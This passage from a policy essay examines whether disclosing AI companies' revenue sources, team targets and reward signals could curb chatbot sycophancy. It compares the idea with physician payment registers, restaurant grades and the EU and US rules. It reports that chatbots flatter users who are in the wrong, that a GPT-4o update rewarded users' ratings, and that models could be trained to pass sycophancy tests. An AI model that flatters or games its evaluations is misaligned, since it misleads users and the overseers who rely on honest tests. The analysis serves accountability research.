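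Later disclosure rules seem to have achieved less. In 2021 the federal register began to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this raised the generic share of these clinicians' prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points compared with doctors, and calls the effect likely clinically insignificant. The gain appears only after adjusting for earlier trends, because the unadjusted share rose slightly faster among doctors. But the share was already about 85%, so it had little room to rise.

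The effect on the payments themselves is also mixed:

- Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, studied four large companies and found that they bought meals for fewer doctors after the federal law. Spending on travel showed no clear change.
- Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, followed payments to 50,000 doctors by the makers of 16 diabetes drugs. Publishing the data online did not change the average payment, but payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed most.
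- Earlier research that Deck and Tracy cite found that in states with public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

Perhaps disclosure embarrassed doctors who took the occasional free lunch, while companies concentrated their money on the doctors who mattered most to sales. If AI companies responded the same way, they might drop a minor incentive that looked bad and keep the most profitable one.

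Patients have hardly used the register. In one survey, *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy*, 63.5% of Americans said it was important to know about such benefits when choosing a doctor. Yet by 2016, two years after the website opened, only 3.1% of patients knew whether their own doctor had received any, according to figures cited in *Orthopaedic Trauma Surgeons' Financial Relationships With Industry*.

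The register may still have reduced their trust. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, surveyed 1,388 adults just as the data came out and again two years later. On a scale from 5 to 25, trust in people's own doctors fell by 0.56 points relative to states that already had disclosure laws, whether or not people knew their doctor had taken money. The decline is small and the comparison group had only 144 people, but the result suggests that news coverage of the worst cases can reduce trust in honest doctors. A public register of AI companies' incentives could likewise make people distrust every assistant equally, which would not help them choose a better one.

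### Grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of disclosure that works. Los Angeles introduced them in 1998 and New York City in 2010. New York inspectors give points for violations, weighted by the risk of illness, and convert the total into an A, B or C that the restaurant must display in its window. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a health benefit there.

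Restaurant grading avoids most of the problems of the doctors' register. Customers don't need to know how a dirty fridge causes illness, because an inspector has already worked that out. They see the grade before they enter, when they can easily go to another restaurant. An owner who loses customers over a C can clean the kitchen and earn an A. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public disclosure has helped, as with health and safety warnings, it has usually done so by changing the behavior of those who must disclose rather than those who read the information.

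The size of the benefit is disputed, though. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that grading in Los Angeles cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit Southern California before grading began. Illness then dropped sharply across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading. In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline but accepted that it was not significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California.

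The critics are probably right that the 20% figure is unreliable, but that doesn't show that grading has no effect. A few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so the effect is uncertain. Grades can also lose their meaning, as in San Diego, where inspectors gave so many high ones that diners learned little from them.

### Warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label can protect a chatbot's users. They recruited 2,800 people online and analysed results from 2,610. Each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone used the same version of GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

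Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a control group saw none. The first group's banner stated only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second group's added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third group's included this warning and a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The table shows how each group differed from the control group, in standard deviations.

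| Measure | AI notice | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of its responses | No clear change | No clear change | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
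| Feeling understood and cared for | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

None of the changes in the last two rows is statistically significant. People who saw an explicit warning thought somewhat less of the chatbot, but they were about as sure they had been right and no more willing to apologize. The bare AI notice, which some chatbot laws require, had no measurable effect.

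Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap, which they did not test. A label may affect what people think of a chatbot, but flattery works by making them feel understood, and the labels did not reduce that feeling. People may also assume that a general warning applies to others. Or the label may give them a false sense that they understand the system and can safely rely on it. The first explanation seems the most likely, since earlier research on people found that flattery works even on those who recognize it as insincere.

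The gap may be narrower than the paper's title implies. The fullest warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.09, although only the first result is statistically clear. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, and their data can't rule out that the explicit warnings reduced people's certainty by as much as 0.2. The experiment also had no group with an unsycophantic chatbot, so it can't show what share of the flattery's influence a label removed. Overall, it is good evidence that any benefit from labels is small, but weaker evidence that there is none.

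These labels described the chatbot's behaviour but did not mention any incentive. A banner explaining that the company trains its chatbot on users' ratings might have a different effect, but readers would have to work out for themselves that such training encourages flattery.

The labels also didn't help people choose between assistants, because a warning that a chatbot may flatter people is true of nearly every assistant. A grade based on how often each assistant sides with users who are in the wrong would let people compare products. The fall in people's willingness to return suggests that companies might lose some users over a bad grade, which would give them a reason to improve but also a reason to train their assistants specifically for the test.

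A label strong enough to make people ignore chatbots could also do harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary, measurably sycophantic assistant still made people's decisions more accurate on average when there was a right answer. Users who discounted all its advice would lose that benefit, like the people in Robertson's study who discounted good advice.

Changing the model looks more promising. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, had a model simulate the other people in a conflict and trained it to prefer replies that none of them would reject. After training, the model sided with users whom Reddit had judged to be in the wrong 34% of the time, down from 75%. This approach doesn't depend on users reading anything, but a company needs a reason to adopt it.

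### What users already suspect

Disclosing that flattery is good for business may not tell users anything new. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Many users believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people engaged and attract subscribers. One compared it to social media, and another cited a GPT-4o system prompt that included the instruction to "match the user's vibe".

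The study doesn't estimate how many users hold this belief, and people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit aren't typical users. The belief may also be partly wrong, since OpenAI described its most sycophantic update as an accident. But users who already hold it would learn little from a statement that the company benefits from return visits.

People responded to their suspicion in different ways. Some asked questions that did not reveal the answer they hoped for, told ChatGPT to challenge them, or compared its answers with those of other assistants. Some skipped the compliments, and others stopped using it for personal matters. Many liked the validation and defended it as emotional support. Advice on how to ask questions might therefore help users more than information about a company's motives, though the study did not measure whether any of these tactics worked.

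### Information for people who can compare

The experiments with coin jars, dice and warning labels all tested people who received one piece of advice and had to decide how far to trust it. Such people have little to compare the advice with and may feel awkward about rejecting it. An auditor is in a much better position because she can put the same question to a chatbot a thousand times, change only what the user seems to want to hear, and compare the answers with those of a less sycophantic model. These conditions are close to those in which Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helps. Published ranking code has already given social media auditors specific things to test in this way.

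The payment registers can be more useful to regulators than to patients. In Australia, Doherty, Lines and colleagues (2026), in *The Elephant in the Operating Room*, compared medical specialties using nine years of records and found that drug companies had paid 52.8% of dermatologists but only 1.3% of emergency doctors. A regulator can use these figures to decide whose prescriptions to examine, but they are of little use to a patient seeing a dermatologist.

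In Massachusetts, the people whose payments became public changed their behaviour before anyone could look them up. AI companies might do the same, since Facebook's staff considered which weight for the angry emoji would be easier to defend in public while the weight was still secret. The diabetes payments are a reason to check whether a company has given up an incentive or only moved it somewhere less visible.

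None of these experiments tested how auditors or regulators respond to disclosure of a company's incentives, so a label's failure with users is not evidence that disclosure to experts fails. But experts have conflicts of interest too. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose accounts that overstated profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Cain's dissertation. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often for the same clients. An auditor who sees an AI company's reward model and launch targets will be of little use if she depends on that company for her next contract.

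## Disclosure laws and proposals

An auditor can examine a company's reward model or launch targets only if the company agrees or a law requires it. The main laws in the EU and the United States require companies to disclose ranking criteria, advertisements and safety plans, but they rarely require AI companies to disclose which metrics their product teams must raise or what their chatbots' training rewarded. Regulators have begun to request some of this information privately, and several proposals would make more of it public.

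### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires online platforms in the EU to list their main ranking parameters, identify the most significant criteria, and give reasons for their relative importance. Verfassungsblog (2023) called this "some progress", because details of how platforms recommend content were still scarce. But Article 27 does not require platforms to disclose numerical weights, like those Facebook used in 2018, or the metric their ranking teams are trying to raise.

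Stricter rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules as a "very large online search engine". According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. These are the duties most relevant to incentives:

| Duty | What OpenAI must provide | Who sees it |
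|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An account of how the service's design, algorithms and use could cause harm | Regulators, then the public in a redacted version |
| Advertising archive | Each ad, who paid for it, when it ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached | Anyone |
| Explanation of algorithms | Their design, logic and testing, on request | Regulators |
| Data access | Data needed to study risks to society | Approved researchers and regulators |

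Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a company to assess risks at least once a year, and also before it releases a feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The assessment must cover harm to minors and to users' mental well-being, so it could include sycophancy. This is one of the few legal duties that apply before a launch, but the company makes the first judgement about which changes are critical. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, so it might well have released the update without a new assessment.

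The advertising archive would help auditors compare free and paid answers, as described earlier, because they would need to know which brands were advertising when ChatGPT recommended them. It will not show how much money each subject brings in.

Because ChatGPT is now officially a search engine, the Act's duties to publish ranking parameters (Article 27) and to label individual ads also don't clearly apply to it. Both duties apply to "online platforms", which the Act defines as services that store information for users and spread it to the public. The EU has older rules on ranking, but Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that they were created purely to protect business users, such as shops that want customers to find them.

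The other gap is that the rules may not cover chat. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, but that most people experience ChatGPT as a chatbot that need not search the web. The Commission does not seem to have separated the two functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, the rules might cover a man's search for divorce lawyers but not a conversation in which ChatGPT tells him that all his marital problems are his wife's fault.

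Researchers will gain less from ChatGPT's public data than they did from social media's, because chats are private, while posts are often public. Approved researchers can also request internal data. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data or suitable alternative data.

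Another EU law, the AI Act, addresses the training objective more directly. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes what the model is designed to optimize for. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it. The AI Office could therefore ask OpenAI which signals it rewards, though a company might answer "helpfulness and safety" unless the office also asked how much weight each signal gets.

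### The FTC's questions to seven companies

The most detailed official questions about incentives come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they "monetize user engagement" and protect children. The companies had to answer, though the FTC was using its power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose.

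The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines AI companions broadly enough to include general assistants that give social or professional advice. For each product, companies must provide:

- monthly revenue by source and by age group
- any link they have found between revenue and how much people use the product
- plans to make chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors
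- daily and monthly users, and the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of time spent
- research on engagement, including A/B tests
- the standards a version had to meet before release, and the job title of whoever approved it

The percentiles would show changes among the heaviest users that an average can hide. The order also asks for monthly counts of complaints, sorted by topic and age group, so FTC staff can compare changes in revenue, use and complaints for the same product. Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025, and its answers to the order may show whether chats became longer in the following months. Outside researchers would need this kind of record to test whether a new revenue source changes a product.

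The order is less precise about training. The FTC asks companies how they trained and fine-tuned their models, but does not specifically request the reward signals or their weights. However, it defines a detailed answer as one that includes every material change, its date and the reasons for it. OpenAI would find it hard to call the ratings it added in April 2025 immaterial after publicly blaming them.

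The public will learn much less than the FTC, which will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously. The FTC might report, for example, that most of the seven recipients, two of which have the same owner, had measured how sycophancy affects retention. Readers could not match that answer to the companies whose chatbots later failed, so they, unlike the FTC's staff, could not check whether the incentive predicted the failure.

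FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in June 2026 that he expected to release the agency's report "sometime next year", according to MLex (2026). That would be faster than usual, since such studies usually take about five years. Ferguson said the FTC had chosen only a few firms because he did not want the report to describe an industry that had already changed. One of those firms, Character Technologies, has since gone bankrupt.

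Ferguson also wanted to understand the market before suing anyone, but that may be changing. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the FTC has opened a separate investigation and is preparing to request documents and executives' testimony.

### The letter from 42 attorneys general

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbots. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the recipients, which include Anthropic, Chai and Replika as well as most of the companies in the FTC's study. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to making 16 changes.

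Citing OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update, the Attorneys General (2025) partly blamed sycophancy on training that gives users' ratings too much influence. Several of their demands concern incentives or training:

- separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety
- judge employees and leaders partly on safety, "instead of just user growth or revenue"
- let independent testers evaluate models before release and publish what they find
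- after finding sycophantic outputs, publish the specific changes to training and evaluation

The last of these would produce a useful explanation, but only after a failure. None of the 16 demands would require a company to disclose its reward signals, retention targets or revenue sources beforehand.

Much of the attorneys general's wording matches a list of remedies that Georgetown Law (2025) had published five weeks earlier, but they left out the items that deal most directly with incentives. Georgetown had also asked companies to audit whether their training data rewarded agreement or flattery, analyse whether they had designed memory features to increase engagement or subscriptions, publish who had authorized each release, and make sure that executives' pay did not reward sycophantic design.

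The letter does ask for permanent on-screen warnings, but these probably help users very little, judging by the experiment with labels on a sycophantic chatbot. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also advises against relying on warning labels. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, and tells lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", but still recommends that chatbots disclose paid content. So people who disagree about how dangerous sycophancy is may still agree on disclosing some incentives.

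The letter is not legally binding, but the attorneys general warned that companies without adequate safeguards might already be breaking state laws on defective products and unfair business practices. At least seven of the signers have since sued OpenAI or Character.AI. They can demand internal documents in these lawsuits, so the cases may reveal more about incentives than the companies' replies to the letter.

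### Minnesota, California and China

Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act goes further on engagement than most states' laws, though it covers social media rather than chatbots. Since July 2025, it has required platforms to publish how they assess users' perceptions of content quality. Platforms must also describe product experiments on 1,000 or more users and report how these affected users' exposure to low-quality or rule-breaking content. An equivalent rule for chatbots would have required OpenAI to publish the results of the A/B test in April 2025. The rule would also have needed a measure of quality other than whether users liked the answers.

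California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is closer in subject but requires little disclosure about incentives. Since January 2026, operators have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, publish a protocol for conversations about suicide, and remind users they know are minors to take breaks. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that users can sue under the law without waiting for a regulator. An operator could obey the law and still train its characters to prolong conversations. An earlier version of the bill would have barred operators from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but legislators removed the ban.

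In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services that would forbid companies from designing a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or making them addicted. This has an advantage over disclosure because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a report and acting on it.

But to enforce a ban on harmful goals, regulators would need evidence of what a company was trying to do. Product managers rarely write down that the goal is addiction, and a target like "raise weekly return from 50% to 55%" could describe either a useful service or a compulsive one. The ban would also probably miss failures that nobody intended. By OpenAI's account, the April update combined several changes that each looked beneficial. Regulators could instead ban particular reward signals, such as conversation length in apps for children, which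 would be easier to check if they could inspect the training.

### Safety laws and the Transparency Index

Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, mostly concern catastrophic risks rather than sycophancy or manipulation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to release a short report with each new frontier model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Harm from a chatbot's separate conversations would probably not meet that definition, even if it affected thousands of people. The law sets the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue, but does not require developers to disclose where that revenue comes from. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

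The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere started in 2023, scores developers on what they publish. Its first edition had 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering data, computing power, risks, use and other subjects. One was whether the developer described the learning objective of each stage of training. A company could earn that point by explaining that it used human preferences to train a reward model, without saying who the raters were or what they tended to prefer. None of the indicators covered the product team's targets or how the developer made money from the model.

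The index could easily add such questions, and it has some advantages over a law, since it covers developers in many countries and can be revised each year. But it scores only whether a company has disclosed something, so a developer that disclosed rewarding flattery would still earn the point for disclosure.

The table summarizes what the rules and requests cover:

| Rule or request | Revenue | Product targets | Training or ranking objective | Who sees the answers |
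|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for all online platforms | No | No | Main ranking criteria | Public |
| EU rules for the largest services | Only an archive of ads | Possibly, as part of a risk assessment | On request | Regulators, approved researchers, public in part |
| EU AI Act | No | No | What the model is designed to optimize for | AI Office, on request |
| FTC orders | Monthly, by source | Plans to increase use | How companies trained their models | FTC; public gets a summary |
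| Attorneys general's letter | No | Only that safety should count | Changes made after a failure | Public, if companies agree |
| Minnesota's social media law | No | No | How platforms assess quality; results of experiments | Public |
| California's companion chatbot law | No | No | No | – |
| California's frontier AI law | No | No | No | – |

### Reward Reports, Better Feeds and Georgetown's questions

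Gilbert and colleagues proposed a more complete record of training objectives in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They observed that a system trained by reinforcement learning can change its users' behaviour, so a description written at launch soon becomes misleading. In a Reward Report, the developer describes what the system is supposed to achieve, which measurable reward stands in for that goal, and how the reward could go wrong. The developer also specifies who can challenge the system's decisions and what would trigger a review, and keeps the report updated, recording each change and the reason for it in a log at the end.

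For ChatGPT, the log would have been the most useful part. Its April 2025 entry would have included a new reward based on users' ratings, and the section on known failures should have included sycophancy. Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control system. Their template focuses on the system and includes little about how a product makes money. It also relies on developers to describe their own likely failures honestly, and the people who chose the reward may be less likely than others to notice its flaws.

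The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* addresses that problem by recommending measurements in addition to the disclosures mentioned earlier. Platforms would keep a random group of users out of product changes for at least a year (what companies call a long-term holdout), compare them with everyone else, and publish the results after an independent audit.

A holdout can detect drift that A/B tests miss. Each A/B test compares a new version only with the one before it, so in the earlier example of five increasingly flattering updates, managers would have seen only a small change each time. They would have seen the whole change by comparing other users with a group that had kept the original assistant all year. A holdout is more expensive for a chatbot than for a feed because the company has to keep an old model running. The people in the holdout also miss real improvements. But for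 a company of ChatGPT's size, a holdout of 1% of users would still include millions of people.

Georgetown Law wrote its questions for regulators and lawmakers. The August 2025 list includes questions about how companies keep measures of accuracy separate from measures of user satisfaction during training, and whether longer memory leads more people to pay for a subscription. In the November list, many of the concerns become requests for numbers, such as how often safety reviews overrode plans to make money in the past year and how many people approved the latest model.

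Some of these numbers would be hard to interpret. A company that reports no safety vetoes may have had no dangerous proposals, or it may have ignored its reviewers. Georgetown also asks what percentage of training data rewards agreement. This figure would be more useful if it covered only cases where the user is wrong.

### A one-page disclosure

A short form could combine the change log from Reward Reports, the team metrics from *Better Feeds* and Georgetown's questions about launches. It would have six lines:

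1. **Revenue.** How the product earns money, and what the company gains or loses when a user sends more messages.
2. **Team targets.** Any metric by which managers judge the product team, with its current value and the value they want.
3. **Reward signals.** What training rewards, who supplies the ratings, and how much each signal influences the result.
4. **Launch rule.** Which results a new version needs, and which would block it.
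5. **Checks for harm.** Which tests the company ran for sycophancy, manipulation and dependence, and the results.
6. **Last change.** The date, and which of the lines above changed.

The second half of the revenue line matters because the same kind of pricing can have different effects. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when less would be better for the user. A company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing from an extra message, but it does benefit from keeping the customer.

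This is how the form would look for the ChatGPT update of April 2025, using what has become public since:

| Line | Entry | When outsiders learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Subscriptions, and usage fees from developers; no advertising | Before the update |
| Team targets | Share of users who return daily or weekly; no figure known | Late 2025, from The New York Times |
| Reward signals | New: users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, added to existing signals; weight unknown | 2 May 2025 |
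| Launch rule | Offline tests, safety tests and an A/B test; good results could outweigh expert testers' doubts | 2 May 2025 |
| Checks for harm | Mostly tests for malicious use; no required test for sycophancy | 2 May 2025 |
| Last change | Release began on 24 April; reward signals changed | Release announced on 25 April; change of reward revealed on 2 May |

On the day of the launch, an outsider could have filled in little besides the revenue line, which had not changed. The third and fifth lines are a warning when read together, because OpenAI had started to reward something known to encourage sycophancy and had no required test for it. Either line alone would have been less worrying. More than a year and a half later, the two unknown entries are still unknown, despite a newspaper investigation and two accounts by OpenAI.

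OpenAI and other companies would probably object most to the third line, since the recipe for a reward is a trade secret. A company could keep the exact recipe private and report how often a signal changes the outcome. This would be easier to interpret than a bare weight, because some signals vary much more than others. Suppose a company scores 10,000 pairs of replies with and without users' ratings. The ratings change which reply scores higher in 800 pairs, and in 600 of those the new winner agrees more with a user who is wrong. Those numbers would alert an auditor but would be of little use to a competitor trying to copy the model. Meta and Chai have published far more than this about their reward models, which suggests that companies can survive such disclosure, although these two may have published only what was safe to reveal.

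Gaming of disclosed information is a bigger problem for social media feeds than for chatbots. Someone who knows a feed's ranking weights can write posts that reach millions of people, but most people gain nothing from knowing that ChatGPT is trained on thumbs-ups. Websites and advertisers that want ChatGPT to mention them could benefit from knowing how it selects sources, so those details may need to stay confidential. Companies could also game the disclosure form by training a model to pass the sycophancy test they report. Independent testers could limit this by keeping their questions secret and replacing them regularly.

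Companies could comply with the form while disclosing very little, for example by writing "we optimize for user value", which would be true of almost any product. The form should require the name, definition and value of each metric. It should also cover any projection that managers use to judge a team, to avoid disputes like the one over Instagram's "milestones".

Documents go out of date when systems change often, as the weights published by Twitter did. The law firm Freshfields says that technical documentation for complex, changing systems "is often difficult to understand in isolation". Both are reasons to use a short form that highlights what has changed. At the pace of its major updates to GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to file roughly five forms a year, plus one whenever it changed a team's target between updates. For a feed whose weights change every week, the rule would need a threshold,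 so that only changes that measurably affect what people see require a new form.

### Limits on compelled speech

In the United States, a law that requires such a form might violate the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make companies speak. In the most relevant case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, X challenged a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that these requirements probably violated the Constitution because they would force companies to express views on controversial subjects. California later settled and agreed not to enforce them.

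Courts are more lenient towards laws that make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its product. Most of the form should have a reasonable chance under that standard because it covers facts, such as whether a company sells advertising, uses customers' ratings in training or judges a team by weekly return rates. Publicly traded companies already have to disclose their revenue and often report their number of users.

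The fifth line is more vulnerable to challenge, because a state that asked a company to explain how its chatbot might manipulate people would be asking for an unflattering opinion. It would be safer to ask which tests the company ran and what the scores were. Even then, a company could argue that a sycophancy test contains a contested judgement, since researchers disagree about whether some tests penalise politeness.

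Keeping the reports confidential might not solve the problem. Another California law required companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to submit the assessments confidentially to the state's attorney general. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also in 2024, the same court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The Maryland law cited in the attorneys general's letter requires similar assessments, so it may face the same challenge. The First Amendment doesn't constrain European regulators, and a form written for the EU could become public in the United States too if companies chose to use one version everywhere.

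### Public and confidential disclosure

Some information is useful only to people who can keep it secret. An auditor can do much more with the reward model itself than with a summary of it, but publishing the model could help competitors. Results for small groups of vulnerable users could expose private details. A public form therefore needs a confidential annex:

| Information | Public form | Confidential annex |
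|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sources and rough shares | Monthly figures by product and age group |
| Team targets | Metric and target value | Bonus plans and internal memos |
| Reward signals | List of signals and how often each changes the outcome | Access to the reward model |
| Launch decision | The rule and the date | A/B results and dissenting opinions |
| Harm | Names of tests and overall scores | Results for heavy, young or distressed users |

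One reason to publish the form is that many people can then check it. When Twitter released its formula, Jeff Allen recognized its similarity to Facebook's the same day, without a regulator having to assign anyone to the task. Publication also creates a claim that can be tested under existing law. Ferguson told MLex that the FTC would rely on its established powers against deception, and that companies' answers would help it judge whether their claims about their products are false. A company that publicly named the wrong launch metric could then face a deception case.

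If a precise answer can lead to a lawsuit and silence cannot, lawyers will recommend silence, so the companies that fill out a voluntary disclosure form would probably be those with the least to hide. A legal duty to disclose would remove the advantage of staying silent, at least where courts allow such a duty.

Confidential disclosure works only if the regulator acts on what it receives. The FTC has asked good questions, but its report is due in 2027, by which time many of the models it asked about will be gone. For disclosure to affect a launch, the company would have to file its form when it begins an A/B test, while most users still have the old version. In April 2025, a regulator with the form and access to the test version could have run a public sycophancy test within a day. It would also have needed staff who could run the test, and either the power to delay the release or a company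 willing to listen.
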